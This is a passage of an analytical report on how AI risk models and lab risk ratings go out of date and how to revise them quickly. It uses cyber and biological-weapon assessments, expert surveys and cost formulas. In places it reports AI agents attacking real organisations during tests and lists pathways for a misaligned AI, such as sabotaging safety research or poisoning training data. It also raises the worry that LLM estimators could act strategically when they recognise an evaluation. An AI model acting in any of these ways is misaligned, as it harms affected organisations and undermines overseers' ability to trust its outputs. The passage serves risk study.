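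OpenAI's cyber ratings are a better guide to changes in capability. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, "High" means a model could make existing routes to severe harm considerably worse, and "Critical" means it could open up new ones. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI rated High at launch, but the rating was a precaution, so the model may not have reached that threshold. In early August, the company said it could not rule out Critical for GPT-6 Astra, and it confirmed the rating on 1 September. The two precautionary judgments were six months apart. The GPT-5.3-Codex rating still stood after that time, but planners could no longer assume that High was the worst case.

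### Ratings in words

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) estimated a "very low", but not fully negligible, risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that led to a later catastrophe. Anthropic used almost the same words for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, and rated the risk for Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models". It raised its estimate to "low" in August. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents.

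Those incidents showed that Anthropic's models could take serious actions outside a test without the company noticing at the time, but not that a catastrophe through misalignment had become easy. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" but chose "low" because it had become less certain. The models had also changed, from Opus 4.6 to the more capable Mythos 5 and an internal system called Model 2. The rating therefore reflects some mixture of greater capability and greater doubt, but it doesn't show how much each contributed.

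The rating scale also doesn't show how far apart two ratings are. Mowshowitz, an outside reader, knows of no strict definition that separates "very low", "low" and "medium". He leaned towards "medium" after reading the same August report, so he differed from the company by about as much as the company's own rating had changed in nearly ten months.

Anthropic's February report had a similar problem. In it, the company called the catastrophic risk from AI automating research very low. In *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. When METR published the review in May, it expected Anthropic to revise the public version of the report. Only the assessor had changed, not the AI systems, so the gap of less than three months measures how long it took to get a second opinion rather than how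 long the estimate stayed valid as capabilities changed.

### Thresholds that move

Anthropic's policy sets capability thresholds that call for stronger safeguards, including one for AI that could automate the company's own research or dramatically speed it up. The policy's changelog shows that Anthropic revised the wording of this threshold in April 2026 and again in July. The July revision addresses a case in which AI progress would have slowed to half its former pace without AI tools, but the tools double it, so the observed pace stays the same. Anthropic decided not to count the threshold as crossed in such a case, because there would be little reason to expect progress to accelerate further.

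That is a defensible reading of the threshold's purpose, but it gives "not crossed" a slightly different meaning in August than in February. In May, Anthropic also revised its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. Mowshowitz worries that the new version covers only whether AI can replace scarce human experts, and could miss other ways AI might help.

He expects that if a model technically crossed a threshold in a way that seemed harmless, the company would change the threshold. The changelog doesn't prove that it has done so. Anthropic says the threshold for automated research has been hard to define in practice. But an outsider who sees only the verdicts can't tell whether a definition changed because the new one was better or because it was more convenient, so a record of old estimates has to include the wording in force at the time.

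Redefinition can also lower an estimate. In September 2023, Anthropic made an AI system's ability to copy itself and survive on its own a trigger for stronger safeguards. Thirteen months later, it changed this to a checkpoint that only prompts more testing, because it no longer believed that the level of ability it had first considered required those safeguards. AI had become more capable in the meantime, but Anthropic had changed its mind about how this ability leads to harm.

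### Forecasts and the RAND studies

A forecast can fail even when the world changes in the direction the forecaster expected. Experts predicted that the 80% time horizon would grow, but they underestimated how quickly. By May 2026, AI systems had nearly reached the length that the experts had forecast for the end of the year.

Anyone who used AISI's doubling time to plan ahead was also treating it as a forecast. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that the later figure starts with the arrival of reasoning systems, so part of the drop from 8 to 4.7 months may come from the choice of period. By April, a UK minister was telling companies that capabilities doubled every four months. A company that had planned around the 8-month figure the previous November would have seen three different figures in five months, though all of them implied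 rapid growth.

The two RAND assessments differ in more ways than any other pair in the table. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), Mouton, Lucas and Guest had teams plan an attack using either the internet alone or the internet and an LLM. Experts scored the plans, and there was no statistically significant difference between the two groups. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025), Brent and McKelvey examined newer models without repeating the experiment. They argued that earlier assessments had relied too heavily on the idea that weapons work requires hands-on knowledge that can't be put into words.

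The models, method, question and authors all changed between the 2024 result and the 2025 assessment. The 2024 result may still correctly describe LLMs from 2023. The 2025 assessment is also open to question, because the later laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues found no clear benefit to novices from mid-2025 LLMs. Giving newer models to new teams under the 2024 rules would show how much of the difference was due to capability. Without such a test, the 17 months between the two publications, both from the same institution, can't be treated as the time the 2024 estimate stayed valid.

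### One assessment, judgement by judgement

The UK's NCSC published *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* in May 2025. It is a good test case because it contains many separate judgements, each with a stated likelihood. British intelligence analysts use fixed terms for likelihood, so "unlikely" means a chance of roughly 25% to 35% and "almost certain" means at least 95%.

Several later statements allow a comparison. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* covers the NCSC's annual report for the year to August 2026. Computer Weekly's *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government* covers an April 2026 open letter from the minister Liz Kendall. Sky News' *UK's top cybersecurity chief warns against AI threats* (2026) quotes Richard Horne, who runs the NCSC.

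| Judgement in May 2025 | Later evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI will make intrusions more effective, frequent and intense (almost certain) | The NCSC finds that AI makes attacks easier, faster and cheaper, ITPro reports | Holds |
| Many systems will fall behind those that keep pace with AI threats (almost certain) | Old equipment and basic weaknesses are still common, ITPro reports | Holds |
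| Attackers will exploit newly announced flaws even faster than within days (almost certain) | Horne told Sky News that the time for critical patches was "coming down to minutes" | Holds, with a new number |
| Finding and exploiting software flaws will be AI's most significant use in cyberattacks (highly likely) | Kendall's letter singles out the same abilities, Computer Weekly reports | Holds |
| More states and other groups will gain AI-enabled tools (highly likely) | The NCSC expects open-weight systems to match GPT-6 Astra in 2027, Help Net Security reports | On course |
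| Critical systems may become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027 (realistic possibility) | The NCSC now thinks repeated AI-powered attacks on infrastructure likely within two years, ITPro reports | Probably too low |
| AI will improve existing techniques rather than create new routes of attack (highly likely) | Most incidents began by familiar routes, but agents under test attacked real organisations | Partly holds |
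| Only highly capable states will soon be able to use AI's full potential in advanced operations | Kendall warned that AI could do work that used to need rare expertise, Computer Weekly reports | Doubtful |
| Fully automated advanced attacks will not appear before 2027, and skilled people will stay involved (unlikely to be wrong) | Agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 without anyone having decided to attack it | Expired after 14 months |

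The NCSC also judged that AI inside companies' systems would give attackers more to exploit, and that poor security would help them do it. The later statements provide little evidence on either point.

The judgements that fared worst all set a limit on what AI or its users would be able to do, while those that held mostly predicted a direction of change. Faster progress than expected breaks a limit but only strengthens a prediction that something will increase. Predictions of direction therefore last longer, but they are less useful. Hardly anyone in 2025 needed an intelligence assessment to learn that attacks would become more frequent. The judgement about automated attacks, which expired, would have been more help to a company deciding whether to pay for security staff at night.

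The NCSC's error on that point was smaller than it looks, because an event with a 30% chance still happens three times in ten. The NCSC also warned in the same assessment that technical surprise was likely. Whether the July attack counts as "advanced" is also debatable.

After the Zero Energy test in December 2026, Peter Haigh said that any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is probably out of date. That would include the NCSC's own assessment, which was then 19 months old. The assessment is a formal product that combines classified intelligence with other material, while Haigh's advice comes from one senior official responding to one test. However, the evidence behind his advice is mainly a change in capability. Help Net Security reports that Haigh told organisations to review their old analyses, and a company that reviewed the 2025 assessment line by line would have kept more than half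 of it.

### Why revisions are easier to notice

All the cases above were noticed because an estimate changed, so they overstate how often that happens. Suppose companies publish 100 risk estimates and revise 20 of them within a year. If journalists cover 80% of the revisions but only 5% of the estimates that stay the same, readers will hear about 16 revisions and four unchanged estimates. They could conclude that 80% of risk estimates are revised within a year, when only 20% are.

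Counting every case can change the picture, as research on medical reviews shows. *Time-to-update of systematic reviews relative to the availability of new evidence* covers all 682 systematic reviews that the Cochrane network published in 2010. By June 2017, their authors had updated 293. Of these, 204 combined trial results for a main outcome, and only eight reached a different conclusion. For 111 of the 204, there were no new trials to add to that calculation. *Time to Update and Quantitative Changes in the Results* cites other research in which 3% to 9% of updated Cochrane reviews changed their results and conclusions.

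These figures are compatible with the 57% that Shojania and colleagues found. They defined a sign much more broadly than a changed conclusion, and they looked for new evidence on every review in their sample. The measured failure rate depends heavily on what counts as failure, because a large change in a number may leave the advice unchanged.

Anthropic kept its misalignment rating at "very low" in three successive reports over about six months, while its best model improved greatly. The August report changed the rating to "low", and The Next Web points out that this change dominated the press coverage. The report's correction on biological weapons received less attention, although it is better evidence of how far to trust such ratings.

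Counting revisions can also make estimates look more durable than they are. Of the 682 Cochrane reviews, 389 had not been updated after seven years, and some of those may have been out of date without anyone having checked. A verdict may also stay the same while the margin behind it shrinks. In August, Anthropic concluded that its models could not yet replace its research staff. Mowshowitz reports that Mythos Preview scored 54.8% and Model 2 62.8% on an internal test of research problems, and that Anthropic thinks a score of about 85% would indicate full replacement. Progress on this test is uneven, since Mythos 5 scored only 50.3%. But the verdict would have been "not yet" for all three models, even though Model 2 came considerably closer to 85%.

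### What stayed useful

Standard lists of attack methods have remained useful. In the year to August 2026, 88% of the incidents at large organisations in the NCSC's report began with attackers exploiting internet-facing applications, sending phishing emails, misusing valid accounts or exploiting remote access services, according to ITPro. Security teams knew all four methods long before LLMs existed, so a modeller who had organised scenarios around them in 2023 could have kept the same headings.

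The categories have lasted partly because they are broad. "Phishing" covers both a clumsy mass email and a flawless message that an AI system wrote for one person. The lists also describe how an attacker gets in but not who the attacker is, so readers would not have learned from them that agents might attack during a test. The number of attacks in a category can rise sharply while the category stays the same.

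Descriptions of how AI could cause harm have lasted longer than estimates of how likely that harm is. Anthropic's August report lists eight pathways by which a misaligned AI system could cause a catastrophe, such as tampering with safety research or poisoning the training data of later models. The company had changed its risk rating since its February report but kept the outline of pathways. The February report's contents list already included the final two, which concern other AI developers and major governments, under slightly different names.

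Mowshowitz suspects that Anthropic's outline has survived because nobody has tested it, rather than because it is right. He argues that much of the harm in the OpenAI incidents was a side effect of agents pursuing some other goal, whereas the outline concentrates on intentional harm. He also objects that arguments against eight pathways the company chose are little evidence against a ninth it did not think of. The outline is probably a sound starting point for the next model, but six months of survival is weak evidence that it is complete.

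Records of harm from before attackers used AI also remain useful, and the NCSC's 2025 assessment helps date the end of that period. In May 2025, the NCSC judged that attackers were almost certainly already using AI to study victims, find flaws and write simple malicious software, so 2025 figures used as a baseline without AI probably include some of its effects. Older records give a cleaner baseline but describe older software and defences, so they are better for measuring what AI has added than for estimating total harm today.

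Advice on which defences matter most has changed least. In its letter of April 2026, the UK government told companies that the steps against AI-driven threats were the same as those against traditional ones. In June, NCSC New Zealand (2026) called effective security controls the best line of defence against the flaws AI was uncovering. After the incidents of that summer, the UK's NCSC again recommended established fundamentals. Haigh's list in December included removing unnecessary internet access, patching, monitoring, protecting administrator accounts and keeping tested backups. Infosecurity Magazine reports that he acknowledged none of these measures was new but said that the urgency was new.

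Government agencies have reasons to keep their advice simple and consistent, so the fact that they repeat a ranking doesn't prove it is right. The old measures also don't guarantee safety. Zero Energy had no security staff, but it did have single sign-on and a separate workstation for administrators.

A better reason to expect rankings to last is that they stay the same if AI multiplies every kind of attack by the same factor. In an invented example, a company faces 500 phishing attacks and 200 attacks on unpatched software a year. An email filter that stops 40% of the phishing prevents 200 attacks, and fast patching that stops 80% of the others prevents 160. If AI doubles both kinds of attack, the filter prevents 400 and patching 320, so the filter still ranks first. If AI doubles phishing but triples attacks on unpatched software, patching prevents 480 and moves ahead. With these figures,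 the order changes once the growth factor for attacks on unpatched software is more than 1.25 times the factor for phishing. AI is getting better at finding and exploiting flaws, which suggests that patching is more likely to move up a ranking than down.

Advice on how quickly to apply a defence goes out of date much sooner than advice on which defence to use. Haigh wants organisations to fix flaws within hours instead of days. A company that patches within three days is usually safe if attackers need five days to exploit a newly announced flaw, but if they need only six hours, it is exposed for most of those three days, even if patching is still the best use of its money.

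## How to revise a risk model quickly and cheaply

The parts of a risk model go out of date at different speeds, so a quick revision depends on finding the outdated parts and leaving the rest alone. That is hard if the reasons for the numbers are scattered through a long document, or if only the people who built the model remember them.

### A register of assumptions

After their workshop with 22 experts, Jackson and colleagues proposed that modellers record the assumption behind each parameter, the evidence for it and their confidence in it. When news arrives, whoever maintains the model would check which assumptions it contradicts. The researchers consider this easier than validating a whole model, which would require comparing its estimates with real outcomes.

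The table applies the idea to the invented ransomware example, in which expected harm is $144 million a year and the regulator's limit is $500 million. The three percentages multiply to the 8% success rate. The last column, which is not part of the workshop's proposal, gives the value at which expected harm would reach the limit if only that row changed.

| Parameter | Value | Assumption | Evidence | Confidence | Value that reaches the limit |
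|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 240 | AI has drawn in a fifth more groups | Expert judgement | Low | 833 |
| Attempts per group per year | 15 | People still run each attack | Incident reports | Medium | 52 |
| Chance of getting in | 20% | Firms usually patch exposed software before criminals can exploit a new flaw | Incident reports | Medium | 69% |
| Chance of gaining administrator rights | 80% | Criminals need weeks to exploit a new Windows flaw | Hacking benchmark | Medium | None (100% gives $180 million) |
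| Chance of encrypting files unnoticed | 50% | Small firms have no security staff at night | Case studies | Low | None (100% gives $288 million) |
| Damage per success | $500,000 | Most victims have usable backups | Insurance claims | High | $1.74 million |

According to *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had written demonstration attacks for 18 of 21 recently disclosed flaws in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. It finished the first within 31 minutes of the patch becoming available. This contradicts the register's assumption that criminals need weeks to write such attacks. The result belongs in the row for administrator rights, because attackers mostly use kernel flaws to gain more control over a machine they are already on.

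Before changing the number, the maintainer has to judge how much weight to give the result. Anthropic was testing its own system, and Halstead and Righetti caution that its cyber results came from expert teams with very large computing budgets. A demonstration is also not a complete attack, and Anthropic had given only vetted organisations access. The maintainer might therefore ask a cybersecurity expert to estimate the chance once criminals have a comparable system, and enter 90% with a date some months ahead. The success rate then becomes 20% × 90% × 50% = 9%, and expected harm rises from $144 million to $162 million.

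The last column would have shown in advance that no result about administrator rights could bring the estimate to the limit. The chance of getting in matters more. It rests on a similar assumption about patching, and if it rose from 20% to 62%, expected harm would now reach $500 million. Kernel flaws provide little direct evidence about internet-facing software, so the maintainer should keep the 20% estimate, lower the confidence in it and look for a test of that step. All this might take a day, compared with up to a month for building a model.

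The assumption that people still run each attack is structural, so if it stops being true, changing the number of attempts will not fix the model. The maintainer should mark such rows as structural in advance, so that nobody responds to many autonomous attacks by only raising the number of attempts from 15 to 20.

Keeping a register current also requires new information. Jackson and colleagues suggest monitoring threat intelligence, incident databases and logs of how attackers use AI services. The companies that run those services hold the logs, so an outside modeller can't monitor every row equally well.

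### Fewer parameters, and parts that several models share

Murray and colleagues asked each expert for 50 sets of estimates per round. With nine experts and two rounds, that makes 900 sets for one of the nine scenarios, and the team says the process takes weeks or months. Re-estimating only two of the ten parameters would require 180 sets. The workshop's participants described modelling and evaluation teams as short of resources, and for such teams savings like this may determine whether they revise a model at all.

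Each extra parameter may also be correlated with the others. Jackson and colleagues point out that five parameters form 10 pairs, while ten form 45. Most models treat parameters as independent, which is rarely justified. For example, an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. A modeller can include the correlations, but then someone has to estimate them.

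The workshop's participants doubted that adding detail to a model is worthwhile with the data now available, because it can make results look more accurate than they are. Halstead and Righetti draw a similar conclusion from forecasting research, where simple models generally match or beat complex ones when data are sparse. They add that readers of a simple model can see which assumptions drive the result, and that its author has fewer ways to influence that result.

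Revisers can save effort by leaving alone any step that already succeeds most of the time. Murray and colleagues don't ask experts about a step whose baseline probability is at least 85%. Raising one such step to 100% would increase the overall chance of success by at most 18%, although doing so for three steps could increase it by as much as 63%.

Modellers can also reuse parts across models. Gaining administrator rights is a step in many attacks, and the nine scenarios include ransomware against both small and large firms. If the models for those two scenarios took AI's effect on that step from one shared module, a single revision would update them both. The module has to specify how the techniques for a step combine. If one technique works 40% of the time and another works 30% of the time, independently, an attacker who needs both succeeds 12% of the time. An attacker who can try both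 and needs only one succeeds 58% of the time, and one who can try only one, picked at random, succeeds 35% of the time.

Modellers can share modules only if they agree on what the steps are. In cybersecurity, they can use MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' objectives and methods. Jackson and colleagues know of no equivalent for biological and chemical weapons, harmful manipulation or loss of control, so modellers in those fields would have to develop one first.

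### A narrow model of computer worms

A modeller can leave a lot out of a risk model. The model by Halstead and Righetti, of the AI governance research organisation GovAI, covers only worms (malicious programs that spread between computers by themselves) that destroy or encrypt data. Two such worms, WannaCry and NotPetya, caused roughly $1 billion and $10 billion of damage in 2017.

Halstead and Righetti concentrate on one bottleneck, which they call elite exploits. These take control of software on more than ten million systems without the victim having to click on anything. The main evidence that these exploits are the bottleneck comes from a leak in April 2017, when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers released some that the US National Security Agency had developed. Within two months, attackers had used them in both worms.

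The model divides attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to the most capable states. For each class, it multiplies the chance that its members could launch a worm by the chance that at least one would want to. It then combines the five results, treating them as independent, to get the chance of at least one attack in a year. Multiplying this chance by the damage gives the expected harm from the first major worm.

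Because the model has so few parts, one new finding usually changes only one number. In an invented example, professional hackers working alone have a 1% chance of being able to launch a worm and an 80% chance of wanting to, and the other four classes together have a 10% chance of attacking. The chance of an attack is 10.7%, so a worm that causes $10 billion in harm would add $1.07 billion to expected yearly harm. If AI raises the hackers' chance of being able to launch a worm from 1% to 25%, the chance of an attack rises to 28% and the expected harm to $2.8 billion.

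Halstead and Righetti also made their estimates conditional. They asked experts how the risk would change if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop elite exploits with three months of full-time work, and separately when this would happen. The median expert expected it in the early 2030s, and the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments) expected it about two years earlier. By mid-2026, Halstead and Righetti could not rule out that a system like Mythos Preview would already meet this condition if anyone could download it without safeguards. The forecast dates looked outdated within a year, but the risk estimates were still usable because they did not depend on when the capability arrived.

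### Several simple models side by side

Workshop participants expected the field to need many risk models instead of one, partly because different decisions require different models and partly because comparing simple models can expose an assumption that nobody would have noticed in any one of them.

The worm report has a good example. To estimate the damage from a worst-case worm, Halstead and Righetti compared several rough methods.

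| Method | Estimated damage |
|---|---|
| WannaCry keeps doubling every 1.2 hours, for 2 to 13 hours longer than it did | $6 billion to $3.9 trillion |
| NotPetya's claimed cost to Ukraine, as a share of its economy, applied to the world | $408 billion |
| Replacing 5% of the world's computers at $500 each | $25 billion |
| Scenarios by the insurer Lloyd's | $85 billion to $193 billion |

The estimates vary widely because those in the trillions of dollars assume that a worm never slows down, although it would begin to run out of vulnerable computers and defenders would disconnect others. Halstead and Righetti settled on about $150 billion as a rough upper bound for a worm today.

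The replacement estimate should be $50 billion, not $25 billion, because five per cent of two billion computers is 100 million, and replacing each costs $500. The error doesn't change the upper bound, and a reader can find it in seconds because the calculation has three inputs. A similar error in a network with hundreds of probabilities could go unnoticed for years.

Weather forecasters often average the predictions of several models, giving more weight to models that have predicted well. Jackson and colleagues recommend something similar for AI risk, but models of catastrophes have no record of successful predictions to base the weights on. Until such a record exists, it is probably better to publish each estimate than to publish only a weighted average. Models with different totals can still be useful if they agree on which measure prevents the most harm. For example, if three models put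 yearly harm at $90 million, $144 million and $400 million, and faster patching prevents the most harm in all three, a company can prioritize patching without knowing which total is right.

Agreement between models provides less support for their estimates if the models aren't independent. Three models that use the same module, benchmark or experts will share any mistakes from that source, which may be why their estimates agree closely.

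### Going back to the experts

If new evidence falls outside the range experts have already considered, somebody has to ask them again. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Halstead and Righetti invited 33 people and paid participants about $700 each on average. Eight experts and 13 superforecasters answered in the summer of 2025. When the survey was repeated that winter, 13 superforecasters but only four experts answered again.

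When a survey has four experts, replacing one of them can look like a change in risk. If their estimates are 5%, 10%, 40% and 60%, the median is 25%. Replacing the person who said 40% with one who says 12% lowers the median to 11%, although nobody has changed their mind. A maintainer who repeats a survey should also calculate the change using only people who answered both times.

Experts also make simple mistakes. In the study by Murray and colleagues, one expert apparently overlooked the baseline and gave a figure three times lower, and another gave the same estimates for every benchmark task. Automatic checks could flag both mistakes. Overconfidence is less obvious. The team tested whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group's average, as they should if they take disagreement seriously. The correlation varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another.

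Superforecasters seem easier to bring back than specialists, based on the GovAI survey. The workshop's participants thought superforecasters could match specialists on some questions, but did not know whether this holds for technical ones, such as how much a given AI skill helps with one step of an attack.

### Language models as experts

LLMs are available at any hour and can produce thousands of estimates. Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. For each question, it broke the benchmark task into steps, judged their difficulty and then estimated the effect on the attack. The team ran only one round of estimates, because letting the simulated experts revise their answers made little difference.

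The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never differed by more than 15%, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. These errors multiply, so if the simulated estimates of the number of actors, the attempts per actor and the damage are each half the human ones, the expected harm is an eighth of the human figure. In the one scenario that both groups assessed, the human estimate of the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times the simulated one.

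An earlier experiment by Quarks and colleagues found that LLM estimates resembled those of the more conservative human experts. Jackson and colleagues describe the LLM estimates as coherent and plausible in direction, but say that nobody has shown them to be accurate. The human estimates are not a firm standard for judging them, since groups of experts disagree.

Simulated experts would probably understate growth in risk, because the gap between their estimates of total risk and those of human experts grew as the benchmark tasks became harder. If the bias were constant, for example if they always gave half the human figure, a maintainer could still use them to estimate how much the risk had changed. The simulated experts also sometimes predicted less uplift from an AI system that could solve a harder task, which makes no sense if that system can also solve all the easier ones. For now, they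 seem most useful for deciding which rows of a register to send to human experts, and for roughly estimating probabilities between rounds of human estimates.

A more fundamental objection is that AI systems would be helping to assess themselves. In the cyber study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 estimated how much criminals would gain from a system as capable as itself, because the team used its Cybench score to represent the best systems of the time.

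Jackson and colleagues worry that LLMs' estimates could become biased or even strategic as the models get better at recognising evaluations. Even without deception, an LLM may underestimate what its own generation of systems can do, because it learns from text written before its release. Using an LLM from another developer would reduce the conflict of interest but not this source of error, which both LLMs would share. A stronger safeguard is for human experts to estimate a random sample of the parameters without seeing the LLM's answers. Human involvement also matters because policymakers may distrust an LLM's estimate even if it is as accurate as a person's.

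### Asking about the total directly

Some critics would skip the detailed model, show experts everything known about a new AI system, and ask how much damage it is likely to cause in a year. Experts can account for effects that a fixed formula omits, such as criminals crowding into a profitable type of attack or victims improving their defences after heavy losses. The critics also give little weight to expert agreement on narrow questions. Experts who agree about every step but not about the total must disagree about how the steps combine, and the modeller's choice of formula hides that disagreement.

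SaferAI's modellers reply that experts find narrow questions easier, and that people who answer a broad question may each be picturing a different attack. A detailed model also shows where the risk comes from, which helps a company choose between defences. But they concede that they don't know whether better answers to narrow questions make up for the errors in combining them. They would like to ask both kinds of question and use the answers to the broad ones to check the model.

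Halstead and Righetti collected both. Their model implied that widespread access to elite exploits would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year to expected damage from the first major worm. When asked directly for the chance of at least one worm causing $10 billion or more in damage in 2026, the median expert raised it 3.5-fold to 41%, and the median superforecaster tripled it to 15%. Dividing by those factors gives starting points of about 12% and 5%, which are reasonable given that there was one such worm between 2009 and 2025, or about 6% a year.

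Answers about total yearly damage were much less reasonable. Even without further AI progress, the median expert expected $15 billion a year and the median superforecaster $10 billion, roughly ten times the historical average. Halstead and Righetti call these figures implausible. They asked people to assign probabilities to ranges of damage, which may partly explain the high figures. The median superforecaster gave a 0.1% chance to damage between $1 trillion and $10 trillion. That range alone adds $1 billion to $10 billion to the expected total, and hardly anyone can tell by intuition whether such a chance is 0.1% or 0.01%.

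The direct answers agreed more closely on the size of the change. Expected total damage rose 4.5-fold for experts and 3.3-fold for superforecasters, close to the increases in the chance of a major worm. For a quick revision, it may be best to ask directly about one well-defined event and see how much the answer has changed. If a small model gives a very different change, the maintainer has reason to look for a missing cause.

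### Two comparators with continuous updates

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) is a risk model that is already updated as quickly as AI risk modellers would like to update theirs. FIRST, an international association of security teams, publishes it to help companies decide which software flaws to fix first. For every publicly listed flaw, EPSS estimates the probability that someone will try to exploit it in the next 30 days.

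The inputs to the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) include a software flaw's age, type and vendor, and whether working attack code is public. A machine-learning model turns these into scores, which FIRST updates every day. The model itself changes much less often. Its developers released four versions between 2021 and 2025, each trained on newer records of real attacks. Updating the scores takes little work because FIRST only has to run new inputs through a fixed model. The map that Murray and colleagues built from benchmark scores to parameters works the same way, but nobody has the records needed to retrain it.

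FIRST has measured how well EPSS works. In October 2023, attackers tried to exploit about 3,900 of some 139,000 flaws. A company that fixed every flaw with a severity score of at least 7 out of 10 would have fixed about 80,000, of which 4% were exploited. If it had instead fixed every flaw with an EPSS score of at least 10%, it would have fixed about 3,700, of which 65% were exploited, but it would have covered 63% of the exploited flaws instead of 82%. FIRST can make this comparison every month because sensors on many networks record attempted attacks, although they miss some. EPSS doesn't estimate how much damage an attack would do.

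Nuclear accident risk is a closer comparison to catastrophic AI risk, because serious accidents are too rare to test a model's estimate of total risk. Nuclear engineers maintain what the International Atomic Energy Agency calls a living probabilistic safety assessment, a risk model they update when the plant changes. They document it so that a reader can trace each part to plant records or to an analyst's assumption, much as in an assumption register. Some operators also recalculate the risk whenever equipment is out of service. For example, if two independent backup pumps each fail 1% of the time, both fail together 0.01% of the time. Removing one for repairs raises the chance of having no working pump to 1% until the repair is finished.

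Nuclear engineers have few actual meltdowns to compare with their predictions, but they have decades of records on pumps, valves and generators. Suppose similar plants have had 2 failures in 1,000 pump starts, and one plant has 3 in 500. Pooling the records raises the estimated failure rate from 0.2% to 0.33% per start, so the plant's model changes for a reason anyone can check.

Neither kind of data exists for catastrophic AI risk. The catastrophes have not happened, and Jackson and colleagues note that possible near misses are poorly documented. Component records would also go out of date faster, because a pump may stay the same for 20 years while developers replace AI systems within months. Some failures can still be counted, such as when a test environment fails to isolate an agent or a filter misses a harmful request.

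Jackson and colleagues also suggest testing individual parameters with experiments. A modeller would compare the result of an uplift trial with the model's prediction before adding the result to the model. The trial has to be precise enough to show that the prediction is wrong, if it is. The 2025 biology trial, for example, was too imprecise to distinguish a prediction of no uplift from a prediction of a doubling.

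### The costs of a light model

Leaving out a parameter can remove an important interaction from the model. For simplicity, Halstead and Righetti treat all attackers in a class as equally capable, so a 25% estimate means a 25% chance that all of them can launch a worm and a 75% chance that none can. If ten willing hackers each had an independent 25% chance, at least one of them would be able to do it 94% of the time. They say that in retrospect a separate parameter for the number of attackers might have been better. They also exclude worms that can rewrite their own code after release, which AI agents might make easier to build, so a low estimate from their model would be weak evidence about AI-enabled worms in general.

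Adding every possible interaction would make the model slow and expensive to revise. A reasonable compromise is to test each omitted interaction with a rough calculation and include it only if it could change the decision. In the ransomware example, a higher success rate might attract more criminals. The revised estimate of expected harm was $162 million, so the number of groups would have to triple before it came close to the limit. If experts think that is possible, the model should include this interaction.

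Frequent small revisions can also make estimates impossible to compare over time. If five changes of method each lower the estimate by 10%, together they lower it by 41%. Real risk could then rise by 69% while the published figure stayed the same. Modelers can fix this by running the old and new versions on the same inputs at every change and publishing both results, which takes minutes for a model with six parameters.

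An author may bias revisions toward a preferred result, and this is the hardest problem to control. Each parameter in the register has a range of defensible values, so an author who prefers a low estimate can choose the low end every time. Lowering all six values by 15% reduces the $144 million estimate to $54 million, and raising them by 15% increases it to $333 million, yet no single change would look suspicious. With ten parameters, lowering each by 15% would cut the estimate by a factor of five. Simple models leave less room for this bias, but frequent revisions give the author more chances to introduce it.

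Modellers can limit their own discretion by stating, before a test, which parameter its result will affect and how. Outside reviewers are a stronger check. Some workshop participants wanted AI developers to build the baseline models and independent evaluators to use their own information to challenge those models. They also warned against letting an organisation audit a developer it sells services to.

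A register that keeps the old values, with the date and reason for each change, lets reviewers check whether the changes tend to go in one direction as well as whether each one is justified. If changes of method were equally likely to raise or lower an estimate, ten in a row would all lower it about once in a thousand times.

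## How often to revise, and when revision stops paying

A team can find the best interval between revisions of its risk model with a short calculation, if it can estimate what a revision costs and how quickly the model loses value without one. The answer will fall between two extremes. Revising every week would keep the model accurate but leave the team little time for other work. Waiting three years would save money, but the team would be basing its decisions on figures that no longer apply.

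### The interval with the lowest cost

Suppose each update costs U and updates are T months apart, so updating costs an average of U/T a month. Suppose also that an up-to-date model causes no loss, but the monthly loss from using an outdated one grows by an amount *a* each month. The monthly loss then rises steadily from zero to *a*T just before the next update, and averages *a*T/2.

Average monthly cost = U/T + aT/2

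A longer interval makes the first term smaller and the second larger. The cost is lowest where its derivative, −U/T² + a/2, equals zero, which gives

T = √(2U/a)

and an average monthly cost of √(2aU). At this interval the two terms are equal. A team that loses far more through outdated figures than it spends on updates should therefore update more often. Businesses use the same formula to decide how often to reorder stock, with the fee for placing an order as U.

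Because of the square root, the best interval changes less than the rate of decay. If a model goes out of date four times as fast, the best interval halves and the average cost doubles. AISI shortened its estimate of the doubling time for cyber capability from 8 months to 4.7, which meant growth was 1.7 times as fast as planners had assumed. If the rate of decay, a, rises in proportion, a team that was updating every four months should switch to about every three.

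The team also doesn't need a precise estimate of *a*. With *U* = 40 and *a* = 5, the best interval is four months and the cost is 20 a month. A team that overestimates *a* by a factor of four would update every two months, and one that underestimates it by the same factor would update every eight. In both cases the cost is 25 a month, which is 25% above the minimum.

### A detailed model and a light one

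In this invented example, all amounts are in thousands of dollars. An up-to-date, detailed risk model is worth 35 a month to a company through better decisions, compared with having no model. Each update costs 40. A light model costs only 10 to update, but it leaves things out, so it is worth 12 a month less even when new. The table shows what each model is worth per month after all costs, if the company updates it at the best interval.

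| Growth in monthly loss (a) | Detailed: best interval | Detailed: net value | Light: best interval | Light: net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 months | 15 | 2 months | 13 |
| 7.2 | 3.3 months | 11 | 1.7 months | 11 |
| 20 | 2 months | −5 | 1 month | 3 |
| 30 | 1.6 months | −14 | 0.8 months | −1.5 |

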